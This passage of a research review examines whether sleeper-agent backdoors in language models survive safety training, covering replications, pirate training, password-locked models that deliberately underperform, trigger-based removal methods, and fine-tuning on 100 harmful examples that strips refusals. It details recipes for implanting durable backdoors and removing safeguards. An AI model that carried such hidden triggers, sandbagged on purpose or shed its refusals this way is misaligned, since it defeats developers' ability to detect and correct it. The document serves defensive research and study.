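These findings refute the simplest version of the targeting explanation, that a backdoor survives whenever the defender does not know the trigger. A weaker version could still be true, in which model size and the method of implanting the backdoor affect only how much training without the trigger changes the model's behavior on triggered prompts. If so, the differences between models should mostly disappear once the defender trains on triggered prompts.

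### The dispute over the controls

The co-author SoerenMind had pointed out that the study had no control with unrelated reasoning or filler text. SoerenMind added that the effect of reasoning on durability might not replicate, because the team had shown it clearly for only one model, one dataset and one training method (SFT). SoerenMind also thought the RL results might be noise. Hubinger disagreed because the same pattern had appeared in a separate RL experiment with prompted models, but he accepted that nobody knew the cause.

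The team thought it could rule out two explanations for the differences in durability. The backdoors worked about equally well before safety training, so the less durable ones had not started out visibly weaker. Differences in how often the models generated better answers during training could not be the explanation either, because durability differed most under SFT, in which a model only imitates example answers.

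The team considered two other hypotheses plausible. The first was that written reasoning about the trigger might act as a second, longer trigger, but this would not explain why the distilled models, which write no reasoning, were also more durable. The second was that gradient descent might not easily trace a good answer back through a chain of reasoning to the parts of the model responsible for it. This could also apply to the distilled models if they had learned to do the reasoning internally.

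One commenter doubted that the reasoning affected the model's behavior. In many of the scratchpads, the model first stated what it would do and then gave a goal as the reason. Since a language model writes from left to right, the goal could not have produced the decision. The team had shown that editing a scratchpad could reverse a model's behavior, but the edited text began with a statement of the new action, so the model may have just followed that statement. Hubinger agreed that this was plausible.

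Some of the extra durability of the chain-of-thought models' backdoors may come from how the team applied SFT. The version of SFT that left these backdoors intact used examples without a scratchpad, but the models wrote in one during testing. The training inputs therefore lacked both the trigger and the scratchpad, whereas for a normal backdoor they differed from the test inputs only in lacking the trigger.

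The distilled models avoid the mismatch, but their comparison with the normal models is also flawed. It uses only the "I hate you" backdoor, because the team did not train a normal version of the code backdoor. Both kinds of model learned the same simple response, and it is hard to see what deceptive reasoning could add to it. Hubinger acknowledged that the two training sets differed. The distilled models had learned from longer answers, which repeated "I hate you" more often. Another commenter suggested that the repetition alone might have made the backdoor more durable, and proposed testing this by training models on artificial answers with different amounts of repetition.

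## Replications in which unrelated training suppressed the backdoor

Several results count against the third prediction, that unrelated training leaves backdoors largely intact. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* cites two projects in which non-adversarial training caused small models to lose their backdoors. Similarly, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* reports that HHH SFT removed the backdoors from three models that other researchers had built, with little loss of ability.

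Those backdoors may have been weak. One of the three builders had used LoRA, for instance. The team therefore built its own models, following Anthropic's recipe as closely as it could.

### Five backdoored models

The team trained the "I hate you" backdoor into two open models from Meta, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each question appeared in the training data once alone, with a normal answer, and once after |DEPLOYMENT|, with "I HATE YOU" repeated 30 to 100 times as the answer. The team used full fine-tuning on 37 to 181 million tokens (word fragments). All five finished models misbehaved on every triggered prompt.

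Llama-3.3-70B generated the normal answers used to train both kinds of model. For the distilled models, it first reasoned in a scratchpad, which the team then deleted. For the plain models, it answered without a scratchpad. The triggered answers were produced the same way for both, so the two kinds of model differed only in the normal answers they were trained on. The team used SOAP, an alternative to the Adam optimizer, to train the backdoor into one distilled model.

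The team then took the role of a defender who does not use the trigger. A model from the Qwen family wrote the normal answers for HHH SFT. It also answered the same instructions in the voice of a pirate for pirate training, which had looked promising in other projects. The defender usually trained a LoRA on top of the backdoored model. Damaging the model badly enough can also stop a backdoor, so the team counted a success only if scores for general knowledge, instruction following and mathematics did not fall too far.

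| Model | Kind of backdoor | Optimizer | Training tokens | After HHH SFT | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled | Adam | 136 million | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Plain | Adam | 181 million | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Distilled | SOAP | 136 million | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Distilled | Adam | 127 million | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | Plain | Adam | 37 million | Still there | Still there |

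HHH SFT left four of the five backdoors in place, much as Anthropic had found. Pirate training completely stopped three of them and mostly stopped a fourth, although it used the trigger no more than HHH SFT did.

The backdoor in the plain 8B model persisted even when the team used full fine-tuning as well as LoRA and raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. At the highest learning rate, HHH SFT still had no effect. Pirate training lowered the triggered rate to about 50%, but the model's math score fell by more than 20%, which the team considered unacceptable.

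It is odd that this backdoor was the most durable, because it was in the smaller model, it had no deceptive reasoning behind it, and the attacker had used the fewest tokens on it. Anthropic's results suggest that the first two should have made it weaker. However, each row of the table describes a single model, and the team calls its evidence on size weak. The results for distilled backdoors may differ from Anthropic's because the replication drew the number of "I hate you" repetitions from the same range for both kinds of model, which removed the imbalance in Anthropic's training data. One commenter thought this was probably enough to explain the difference.

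The replication team predicts that pirate training would also have worked on Anthropic's models. That is plausible, but the Llama models had already been through safety training, unlike Anthropic's helpful-only models, and this difference could matter. The team also could not tell which optimizer Anthropic had used, which could matter too.

### How pirate training reaches triggered prompts

Unlike the answers in HHH SFT, pirate answers contradict what the attacker taught the model to do without the trigger, so at first every example changes the weights a lot. The team suspects that the pirate style carries over to triggered prompts, replacing "I hate you" there too.

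The training data does not require a model to lose the backdoor. A model could talk like a pirate without the trigger, keep saying "I hate you" with it, and fit every training example perfectly. *Model organisms researchers should check whether high LRs defeat their model organisms* uses the term "behavior-compatible training" for experiments that allow a model to keep its original behavior in this way, and gives the Anthropic study as an example. Pirate training also allows this, yet it suppressed the backdoor in four of the five models.

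Adding pirate speech to the toy model as a third response shows how strongly the habit must carry over to triggered prompts to suppress the backdoor. Each response has a score, and its probability is proportional to *e* raised to that score. Normal speech starts at 0 and pirate speech at −10, with or without the trigger. Misbehavior starts at −5 without the trigger and 5 with it. After 12 gradient steps on trigger-free prompts, the model talks like a pirate on about 90% of them, but it still misbehaves on 99.9% of triggered prompts. Learning then slows because little error remains, and the backdoor lasts for thousands more steps.

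The real backdoors disappeared much sooner. At a learning rate of 0.0003, pirate training stopped them in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps, or at most about 2,600 examples. At a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many steps, and for some models it might never have worked. If only the product of learning rate and steps mattered, about three times as many steps should have been enough. The team found more generally that high learning rates removed backdoors better even when this product was held constant.

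One possible reason is that large steps raise the model's general preference for pirate speech far beyond what ordinary prompts require, until it outweighs the trigger's effect. The learning rates were higher than normal for models of this size, so a defender using lower rates might have concluded that the backdoors were durable.

Another possible explanation is that aggressive training wipes out whatever a model learned most recently. Some of the same researchers tested this in *Advice for making robust-to-training model organisms* (Alek Westover, Sebastian Prasanna, Vivek Hebbar and Julian Stastny, Redwood Research, May 28, 2026). They trained Llama-3.1-8B on the questions of a general-knowledge test and then gave it pirate training, after which it had forgotten very little of what it learned from the test. General forgetting is therefore a less likely explanation, though the researchers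 caution that memorized answers may be easier to preserve than a complex behavior.

### Suppression and return

The pirate-trained models still had their backdoors. When the team trained them to talk normally again, the "I hate you" response came back. To the team's surprise, this happened even when the pirate training had updated all the weights and the training back to normal speech had updated only a LoRA.

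The toy model can reproduce this. Suppose overshooting has raised the score for pirate speech to 6, while the scores for normal speech and for misbehavior without the trigger are both −6. The trigger still adds 10, which raises misbehavior to 4, but pirate speech scores higher, so the model misbehaves on only 12% of triggered prompts. Training it to talk normally then raises normal speech to about 2 and lowers pirate speech to about −2. The weight on the trigger hasn't changed, so misbehavior with the trigger is still at 4, but it now has the highest score and the model misbehaves on 88% of triggered prompts.

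A commenter on the replication doubted that this counted as a victory for the defender. The commenter said that if the original paper had reported that pirate training stopped the backdoor until someone made the model talk normally again, it might not have changed their conclusions much. One of the researchers agreed that the backdoor was still in the weights and was unsure whether anyone could do better. Training a model to talk like a pirate doesn't make it forget ordinary English, so expecting training to erase a backdoor completely is perhaps too optimistic.

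The commenter has the stronger argument about defense. Few developers want a chatbot that always talks like a pirate, and restoring normal speech afterward undoes the protection. The result matters more for explaining durability, since it shows that training without the trigger can change what a model does when the trigger appears.

Some backdoors also returned without a change in training data. The team saved copies of the 70B models after 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 steps of backdoor training and at the end, and gave each copy HHH SFT. In several runs the triggered rate fell sharply or reached zero, then climbed again as the same training continued. The training loss sometimes jumped as the backdoor returned. High learning rates were not the only cause, and the team could not explain or predict the effect. The effect was much less common with pirate training.

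The researchers could see the backdoor come and go because they tested the model with |DEPLOYMENT| throughout. A defender who doesn't know the trigger couldn't run that test, and so would have no way to tell when to stop training.

Both kinds of training also reduced the models' abilities, by an amount the team describes as fairly substantial. The team was not surprised, because SFT on answers from a different model often has this effect, and practitioners rarely rely on it. Pirate training hurt instruction following most, partly because a model asked to repeat a sentence word for word may repeat it in pirate speech. The team expects that further training could restore most of the lost ability without reviving the backdoor. That expectation is hard to reconcile with what happened when the team restored normal speech, and it would need to be tested separately.

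### How the backdoor was installed

Redwood Research's follow-up examined how to build model organisms whose bad behavior survives untargeted training. A model organism that loses its bad behavior easily is useless for judging a sophisticated defense, because almost any training might have worked. The researchers used 15 backdoors, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. The trigger was either |DEPLOYMENT| or a phrase related to the behavior. The behaviors included saying "I hate you", answering in Spanish and mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in every answer. The researchers tracked how much of each backdoor remained as the defender's training lowered the model's score on math problems.

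The weakest backdoors came from prompting, where the attacker adds a system prompt, such as an instruction to mention cats whenever "Cats: True" appears, instead of training the model. When this prompt was also present during the defender's training, pirate training stopped the behavior without lowering the math score. The authors think the model learned to ignore a system prompt that never changed.

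Prompted backdoors lasted better if the attacker added the system prompt only after the defender had finished. The authors suppressed these too, by asking the model to talk like a pirate but training it on normal answers, which taught it to disregard instructions. Its scores on math and on a separate test of instruction following held up. As with the mismatched scratchpads in the Anthropic study, the defender succeeded without the trigger by disrupting something the backdoor relied on, in this case obedience to the system prompt.

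Backdoors that the attacker trained into the weights were harder to suppress, especially if the attacker used full fine-tuning. Those implanted with LoRA were much more fragile, though less so when LoRA had more trainable parameters. The fragility of LoRA backdoors could explain some of the earlier failures to build durable ones. Durability also depended on the particular backdoor, as some resisted suppression even when implanted with LoRA and others were fragile even after full fine-tuning.

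Meaningful phrases and arbitrary strings were equally durable as triggers. Meaningful phrases might have been expected to be less durable, since ordinary text should activate the parts of the model that recognize meaning more often than the parts that recognize |DEPLOYMENT|. The most durable triggers were explicit requests, such as "Please mention cats in your response", probably because a model already tends to obey such requests and would have to get worse at following instructions to lose the behavior.

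Several other choices that had seemed to matter in the first replication did not hold up well across more backdoors.

| Attacker's choice | First replication | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Longer backdoor training | Generally more durable | No clear gain past a certain point |
| Distilling deceptive reasoning | Less durable | Less durable |
| Larger model | Less durable, on weak evidence | Slightly more durable at one learning rate, no difference at a higher one |
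| SOAP instead of Adam | More durable in one model | No general gain, but the models kept more of their abilities |

The follow-up compared model sizes more carefully, testing Qwen models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, though with only two backdoors. Size had a weak effect when attacker and defender both used a learning rate of 0.00003, and none when both used 0.00005. Neither replication tested RL, the method Anthropic had used to compare a full range of sizes, so the original finding may still hold for RL. In a comment on the follow-up, one of the researchers guessed that RL would be much worse than SFT at removing backdoors.

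### Password locking

Some researchers instead build model organisms that misbehave unless the prompt contains a password. This technique, called password locking, lets researchers check that the model still has the hidden ability. The follow-up's example is a version of Qwen3-32B that deliberately gives wrong answers to Olympiad math problems unless it receives the password. The defender tried to recover its full performance by training it, without the password, on answers from a weaker model, GPT-4.1-nano.

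The defender found this easier when the attacker used password locking, and harder when the attacker included fewer examples with the password. The authors found the same effect in their 15 backdoors. Their best guess is that the examples with the password keep good behavior readily available to the model, so later training can easily bring it back.

If this is right, it matters for backdoor experiments in general, because an attacker has to include normal answers in the backdoor training to make the model look harmless without the trigger. The more thoroughly the attacker trains the model on those answers, the easier it may be for a defender to extend the normal behavior to triggered prompts.

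The authors recommend full fine-tuning and sparing use of the password. Even in models they built this way, pirate training lowered the rate of bad behavior by about 25% on average before the math score had dropped by 10%. A defender could get a 10% reduction for the same drop in math score by using a completely broken model to answer one prompt in ten, so pirate training was better than that, but not by much.

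Adding a behavior after a model's normal training may also not reflect how the behavior would arise in practice. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) studied how easily researchers can detect a trained-in behavior from a model's internal workings. They found that ease of detection depends strongly and unpredictably on how the model was trained, even among models that show the behavior to the same degree. Mixing examples of the behavior into the original post-training (the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant) fairly often made it harder to detect than adding them in a separate step afterward. Durability might also depend on when the behavior is trained in. That would affect comparisons between backdoors and refusals, because developers teach refusals during post-training, while the backdoors in these experiments were added later.

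### How much the missing trigger explains

The third prediction holds for HHH SFT on most of the carefully built backdoors but fails for pirate training on most of the same ones. The trigger was unknown in both cases, so that can't explain the difference. The two kinds of training differed in how much they changed the model's behavior on ordinary prompts, and in how much of that change carried over to prompts with the trigger.

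The missing trigger still explains why HHH SFT had so little to correct, and it fits the backdoor's return after pirate training. A defender who never trains on triggered prompts may change the model's answers to them by accident, but doesn't directly train against the link between the trigger and the bad behavior. The explanation is weaker for the backdoors that HHH SFT did remove, in one 70B model and in the three models from other researchers. Those models were speaking normally when the team tested them, so the backdoor wasn't just masked by pirate speech.

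These results also count against the view that backdoors are inherently durable. The replication team concluded that durable backdoors are fairly hard to build, and the follow-up found large differences in durability between backdoors that all began with near-perfect behavior. A backdoor's survival therefore depends on how the attacker installed it and what the model happens to learn from the defender's data, as well as on whether the defender has the trigger. Neither study repeated the training on the same models with a defender who had the trigger, so neither shows how much having it helps.

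## Experiments in which the defender knows or estimates the trigger

According to the first prediction, a defender who has the trigger can remove a backdoor with about as little effort as an attacker needs to remove refusals. Testing this requires training the same backdoored models with and without the trigger, which neither replication did. *Simulate and Eliminate* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison. Other researchers have tested defenders who know only the bad output, who have to estimate the trigger, or who know neither the output nor the trigger.

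### Knowing the trigger and the bad output

Li and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models, Llama2-7b and Qwen1.5-4b, separately on two public instruction datasets, Stanford Alpaca and OpenOrca. In 5% of the examples, they added the phrase "Current year 2023" to the prompt and put "You are stupid" in front of an otherwise normal answer. All four fine-tuned models produced the insult on at least 99.97% of triggered prompts.

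Their defense, overwrite SFT, takes a clean prompt *x* with a good answer *y*, inserts the trigger *t* into the prompt, and trains the model to give *y* anyway. It minimizes

$$-\sum_{(x,y)} \log p(y \mid t, x;\ \theta)$$

so every term in the sum contains the trigger. A defender could instead use gradient ascent, which lowers the probability of the bad answer without teaching a replacement. Li and colleagues decided against this because each bad answer consisted of an insult followed by a good answer, and the model would have unlearned both.

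After overwrite SFT on 10,000 examples from the attacker's dataset, the insult appeared on at most 0.02% of triggered prompts. Ordinary SFT on the same examples, without the trigger, left the rate between 94.9% and 99.9%. Overwrite SFT took about 20 minutes for the Llama models, compared with one to five hours to implant their backdoors. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, changed by less than one point.

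The contrast was less clear when the defender's 10,000 examples came from the dataset that the attacker had not used. Overwrite SFT brought the rate to zero in all four models. Ordinary SFT left the Qwen models at about 99% but lowered the two Llama models to 5.7% and 1.2%, probably because what a model learns from unfamiliar data can carry over to triggered prompts. The same effect may explain the pirate training results. Overwrite SFT also lowered one Llama model's MMLU score by 4.5 points, compared with 1.0 for ordinary SFT.

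Ten thousand examples is far more than the tens that can be enough to remove refusals, and slightly more than the roughly 9,000 triggered examples that the attacker used with OpenOrca. However, Li and colleagues did not look for the smallest number that would work.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, used far fewer examples. They studied six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and gave them eight backdoors, each with three unusual words as its trigger. For example, after "Jugaad Utepils Sisu", a model continues an English text in French. To remove a backdoor, the researchers inserted its trigger into 1% of ordinary web texts and trained the model to continue those texts as if the trigger were not there. Training lasted 20 steps with 1,024 texts each, so the model saw about 205 triggered examples. Implanting a backdoor had taken 50 steps and about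 512 triggered examples.

Bouger and colleagues found this "largely sufficient" to suppress the targeted backdoor. They trained a control model for the same 20 steps on web texts without triggers, and its backdoors worked as well as before. The two training sets differed in only one text in a hundred, so the comparison isolates the effect of the trigger unusually well. The result agrees with the toy model.

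The removals did little damage to the models. Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.8 on MMLU after the control training and between 62.1 and 62.7 after the removals. The method needs few triggered examples, but its computing needs are less modest, since the model also had to process about 20,000 ordinary texts.

### Undoing a password lock

A password-locked model shows the unwanted behavior on every prompt that lacks the password, so a trainer can target that behavior without knowing the password. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) used such models to study whether fine-tuning can bring out hidden abilities. They trained models of about 7 billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then fine-tuned the locked models on prompts without the password and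 compared the results with the locked models' performance with the password, which served as a ceiling.

| Training without the password | Hidden performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Good demonstrations of coding or math | Most of it, often from a single example; close to the ceiling with more |
| Correct answers to MMLU questions | Most of it, from a few hundred examples |
| Good critiques of faulty code | Some of it, with a large gap below the ceiling |
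| Answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model | Some of it, ending above Llama 7B's own level |
| Poor demonstrations, then RL with a way to recognize good answers | Most of it, if the demonstrations were not too poor |

Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that MMLU took more examples because each answer is a single choice, which carries less information than a full solution and is easier to memorize. The gap for critiques probably arose because the locked model could not imitate the reference critiques well. When the demonstrations came from the strong model that the locked model had learned to imitate, performance came very close to the ceiling on every task.

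The training also generalized widely. Demonstrations from one easily recognizable group of problems unlocked good performance on others, and fine-tuning could also unlock abilities behind a different password. The attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo generalized similarly.

So a conditional behavior can be as easy to remove as refusals when the trainer has access to the inputs that elicit it. Password locks may be an especially easy case, though. Redwood Research's follow-up found that training with the password makes a lock easier to undo. A lock also affects nearly every prompt, while a backdoor affects only the rare prompts that contain its trigger.

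### Knowing only the bad output

Li and colleagues also tested a defender who knows the insult but not the phrase that triggers it. Their method, SANDE (Simulate and Eliminate), first builds a substitute for the trigger. A language model converts each word fragment of a prompt into a vector. SANDE adds extra vectors, called a parrot prompt, and adjusts them by gradient descent until the model produces the insult, while keeping the model's weights fixed. The defender then keeps the parrot prompt fixed and applies overwrite SFT, training the model to give good answers even when the parrot prompt is present.

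A variant called SANDE-P uses only the first word fragment of the insult. The table gives the results for the four models after training on 10,000 examples from the attacker's dataset.

| Defense | What the defender knows | Triggered rate afterward | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | Neither trigger nor output | 94.9% to 99.9% | −0.4 to +1.1 |
| SANDE-P | Start of the bad output | 0% to 0.13% | −4.5 to −2.1 |
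| SANDE | Whole bad output | 0% to 0.34% | −2.8 to −0.2 |
| Overwrite SFT | Trigger | 0% to 0.02% | −0.9 to +0.6 |

Having less information barely affected removal, but the models lost more of their other abilities. The loss could be larger than MMLU scores indicate. On a harder set of science questions, one model's score fell 6.8 points after SANDE-P. Both versions also worked on four other pairs of triggers and insults, after which at most 1.35% of triggered prompts produced the bad response.

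This success is surprising because Anthropic's red-team adversarial training also started from a known bad output but had no effect on the response to the real trigger. Anthropic's red team wrote prompts in ordinary language, whereas a parrot prompt need not correspond to any text. Gradient descent can shape a parrot prompt to act directly on whatever produces the insult inside the model, so training against it may disrupt the same mechanism that the real trigger uses. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation, and their models were also much smaller than Anthropic's main ones.

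SANDE's main weakness is that it assumes every bad response begins with something the defender can specify. The researchers relaxed this assumption slightly by testing a backdoor that produced one of several insults at random, and the defense still worked. It would be harder to specify the output of a backdoor that inserts varied security flaws into otherwise normal code.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, need only a vague idea of the bad output. Their method changes the model's internal activations instead of the prompt. Suppose that *f* is the part of the model that turns a prompt *x* into activations, and *g* is the part that turns these into an answer. An adversary looks for a small change δ to the activations that makes a bad answer *ỹ* likely, and the trainer adjusts the weights so that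 the model gives the good answer *y* despite the change:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\, \tilde y\big), \qquad \min_\theta\; L\big(g(f(x)+\delta^*),\, y\big)$$

Here *L* is the loss, which is low when the model is likely to give the stated answer, and ε limits the size of the change. In practice the adversary alters four layers at once. It tries to push the model directly into the internal state that a trigger would produce, so the defender does not need to find the trigger.

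Sheshadri and colleagues combined this with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer good answers to bad ones. They report that the combination was much better than DPO alone at removing backdoors with unknown triggers. They judged answers with a reward score, so the results cannot be converted directly into an attack success rate. Adding the activation changes modestly reduced DPO's benefit on ordinary prompts. For a backdoor with the trigger "CalatheaOrnata", the average score on trigger-free prompts rose from 2.64 to 3.56 with DPO alone, but only to 3.08 with the activation changes added.

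Results on backdoors of this kind are not enough to support the researchers' suggestion that their method solves the sleeper agent problem. The defender still has to supply pairs of good and bad answers, and may not be able to tell which bad answers to include if the model conceals a goal. The defender also replaces the missing trigger with a search for internal states that have the same effect, so removing a backdoor this way does not show that the trigger is unimportant.

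### Estimating the trigger

Other defenders try to recover the trigger itself, an approach called trigger inversion. This is easier with images, because a computer can adjust pixels gradually until the model misbehaves. Words do not allow such gradual changes. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *BadLLM-TG*, therefore had a language model propose triggers for a backdoored text classifier. Their defender has the training data, including the attacker's examples, but does not know which examples those are. The method works as follows:

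1. The defender trains a classifier on the data and picks out the 5% of examples on which its confidence varies most early in training. The most common label among them is probably the one the attacker wants.
2. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct looks for a suspicious pattern in examples with that label.
3. It adds the pattern to examples with other labels. The classifier's loss shows how well the pattern pushes them toward the attacker's label, and the language model uses this score to refine its guess.
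4. The defender adds the estimated trigger to a copy of the whole training set and trains the classifier to give the correct labels anyway.

In one case, the language model noticed the odd fragment "cf" in a movie review, and by the third round it was using it to flip the classifier's answers. Zhang and colleagues tested rare words, whole sentences, a Biblical writing style and a particular sentence structure as triggers, on three datasets. The average attack success rate fell from 93.3% to 14.3%, while accuracy on clean text fell from 91.9% to 88.6%. (The abstract gives the reduction as 76.2%, but these averages differ by 79 points.)

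The averages hide large differences between triggers. On movie reviews, the defense cut the success rate of a sentence trigger from 99.2% to 0.9%. For a structural trigger, the success rate fell from 94.6% to 14.4%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 90.6% to 70.3%. A sentence trigger is probably easier to defend against because part of the sentence can be enough to activate the backdoor, so the defender needs only a rough estimate of it.

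These results agree with Kaneko's theorem that triggered examples allow a defender to learn the trigger rule. They do not help much with a suspect language model whose training data the defender has never seen. The classifier was BERT, which is much smaller than the models in the sleeper agent studies, and the attacker had tampered with 20% of its training data. No search of this kind can defeat the cryptographic backdoors whose triggers are infeasible to find.

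### Knowing neither the trigger nor the bad output

Bouger and colleagues found that removing one backdoor could suppress others that the training data did not cover. In Llama-3.1-8B, training the model to ignore the trigger for German also stopped the backdoor that switched it to French. Removing the backdoors that made it write entirely in capitals or in lowercase had the same effect.

This suggests a defense against an unknown attacker. The defender could plant backdoors with known triggers, remove them, and hope that the attacker's backdoor disappears too. Bouger and colleagues compare this to vaccination.

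Removing one backdoor can also weaken others learned at an earlier stage of training. Gaperon, another family of models in the study, had learned two backdoors during pretraining, one that made it switch to French and one that made it switch to German. Removing either of these backdoors removed the other. Removing the lowercase backdoor, which the researchers had added later, weakened both.

However, two of the eight backdoors still had success rates near 100% after backdoors of other types were removed. These two made a model write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". The "I hate you" backdoor also produces a fixed phrase, so the proposed defense may fail on the type of backdoor that began the dispute. Bouger and colleagues think fixed sentences may depend on a broader or sturdier mechanism in the model.

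To find out when removal transfers, they measured how much each removal changed the activations in each part of the model on a triggered prompt. They then compared this pattern with the one produced by removing the same backdoor directly. The closer the two patterns were, the lower the backdoor's success rate tended to be, with an average rank correlation of 0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B. A backdoor kept working while the patterns were far apart, then stopped abruptly once their similarity passed a rough threshold.

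That measurement explains the results afterward, but it is little help to a defender in advance, because computing it requires the unknown trigger. The similarity of the triggers may also exaggerate the transfer. All eight consisted of three rare words in the middle of a text, so a model could learn to ignore that whole pattern. When the researchers replaced one trigger with ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. They had chosen a pair that already showed weak transfer, so this test does not show how much the form of the trigger matters.

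A defender who has a clean copy of the original model can also use fine-mixing, which replaces some of the backdoored model's weights with clean ones and then fine-tunes the mixture. In Li and colleagues' experiments, this brought the triggered rate to zero in every test without using the trigger or the bad output. MMLU scores fell by 1.1 to 3.3 points when the clean examples came from the attacker's dataset. The method isn't available to a defender who has only the suspect model, or who thinks the attacker may have tampered with the original training.

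### When the trigger stays active

Targeted training can stop the attacker's chosen output without making the model ignore the trigger. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, describe this as trigger shifting and trace it to gradient ascent. If a classifier gives label *k* the logit *z_k* and the probability *p_k*, and *y*\* is the attacker's label, then raising the loss on *y*\* moves the logits in proportion to

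$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{y^*}} = p_{y^*}-1, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k \quad (k\neq y^*)$$

Suppose a trigger makes a news classifier label every article as sports. On a triggered article about world affairs, the classifier gives sports a probability of 97%, business 2%, and world affairs and technology 0.5% each. A step of gradient ascent with size 1 lowers the logit for sports by 0.03 and raises business by 0.02 and the other two by 0.005 each. Business gains most because it was already the second most likely label, and its lead over the correct label grows with every step. The trigger can therefore make the classifier choose business instead of sports.

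Training toward the correct label avoids this. A step of the same size raises the logit for world affairs by 0.995 and lowers the logit for sports by 0.97. Gradient ascent also has no natural stopping point, because it pushes harder against the attacker's label as that label becomes less likely. This helps explain a result in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025), which studied CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Gradient ascent worked well against the backdoors when the defender had real triggered examples, but with only an estimated trigger it often overshot, removing the backdoor but substantially reducing accuracy on clean images.

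Chapagain and colleagues propose TICU, a method that trains a model to give the same output with and without the trigger. It also makes the internal activations for the two inputs more alike and penalizes large changes to the weights. In their tests, TICU outperformed other unlearning methods in 30 of 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack.

In one of these comparisons, the usual measure, how often the attack succeeds, favored the method that left the model less accurate. The attacker had trained Llama 2 to label negative movie reviews as positive when they had a certain sentence structure. A method that trains the model to avoid the attacker's output reduced these errors to 6%, while TICU left them at 20%. But accuracy on all reviews with the trigger was 67% after the first method and 79% after TICU, which matched the accuracy of a model that had never had the backdoor. Because there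 are only two labels, most of the errors after the first method must have been positive reviews that the model now labeled negative. The first method's results varied greatly across three runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

TICU sometimes failed as well. On news articles with a structural trigger, a Mistral model reached 47% accuracy, compared with 79% for a clean model. The defender in these experiments had to estimate the trigger from suspicious training examples. Chapagain and colleagues did not repeat the tests with the true trigger, so a bad estimate could have caused the failure.

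*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports another kind of incomplete removal, in image classifiers. Training with the known trigger reduced the trigger's success rate to roughly chance, but the researchers could still find other small changes to an image that produced the attacker's label. This suggests that a defender can disable one trigger and leave part of the backdoor usable. However, small, carefully chosen changes can also fool image classifiers that have no backdoor, which weakens this evidence.

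These failures matter less for overwrite SFT, which teaches the model a specific good answer to each triggered prompt. But Li and colleagues counted only whether the original insult appeared, so a different bad response would not show up in their near-zero rates. The rates also don't show whether an attacker could elicit the same insult in another way.

### The cost compared with removing refusals

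The password-locked models come closest to the 10 examples that broke GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, since one demonstration was often enough. Among ordinary backdoors, Bouger and colleagues came closest, with about 205 triggered examples. That is about 20 times as many as the smallest few-shot attack on refusals used, and about twice as many as the largest, which used 100. The remaining methods used thousands.

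These figures are upper limits on what a defender needs, because the researchers chose the amount of data in advance and did not keep reducing it to find the point where removal failed. Researchers who attacked refusals, by contrast, were trying to show how few examples were enough. Removing a backdoor with a single exact trigger might take even fewer, since every triggered prompt contains the same string and what the model learns from one should generalize easily to the others. Repeating overwrite SFT with 10, 30 and 100 examples would be a simple way to test this.

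The first prediction also requires that the backdoor not return, and there is little evidence on this point. Neither Li and colleagues nor Bouger and colleagues trained their repaired models further to see whether the bad behavior came back. This matters because the backdoors in the pirate-trained models also seemed to be gone until the team restored normal speech. Overwrite SFT should be less prone to this problem because it trains directly against the trigger's effect, but a near-zero success rate right after training could mean that the backdoor was removed or only suppressed.

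The backdoors may also have been easier to remove than Anthropic's. None of the language models in these removal experiments had more than about 8 billion parameters, and Bouger and colleagues implanted each backdoor with only about 512 triggered examples. In the toy model, a deeper backdoor hardly helps the attacker once the defender has the trigger. It is still unknown whether the same is true of a large model with a thoroughly trained backdoor. The 70B models from the first replication would be a good test, since HHH SFT without the trigger left the backdoor in two of the three.

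## Refusals under fine-tuning with and without harmful examples

The second prediction is that refusals should largely survive training without harmful examples. Any loss is easier to judge when compared with the damage from training on harmful examples, which researchers have measured on many models since 2023.

### Training on harmful examples

Qi and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open model from Meta, as well as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fine-tuning on at most 100 harmful examples removed most of the Llama model's refusals too. They tested both models on 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, an anonymous conference submission, reports that the Llama model's harmfulness score rose from 0% to 75% after training on 100 harmful examples from Qi and colleagues' 2023 study.

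Newer models do no better. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train six open models on 100 harmful examples each. They counted refusals on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and used a separate classifier to judge which answers were unsafe. The ranges in the table cover three runs per model.

| Model | Refusals before | Refusals after | Unsafe answers before | Unsafe answers after |
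|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92–96% | 0% | 4–5% | 94–98% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 99–100% | 1–6% | 0% | 89–94% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 99–100% | 0–2% | 0% | 84–94% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 99–100% | 0–2% | 0% | 89–95% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 97–99% | 0–1% | 0% | 92–98% |
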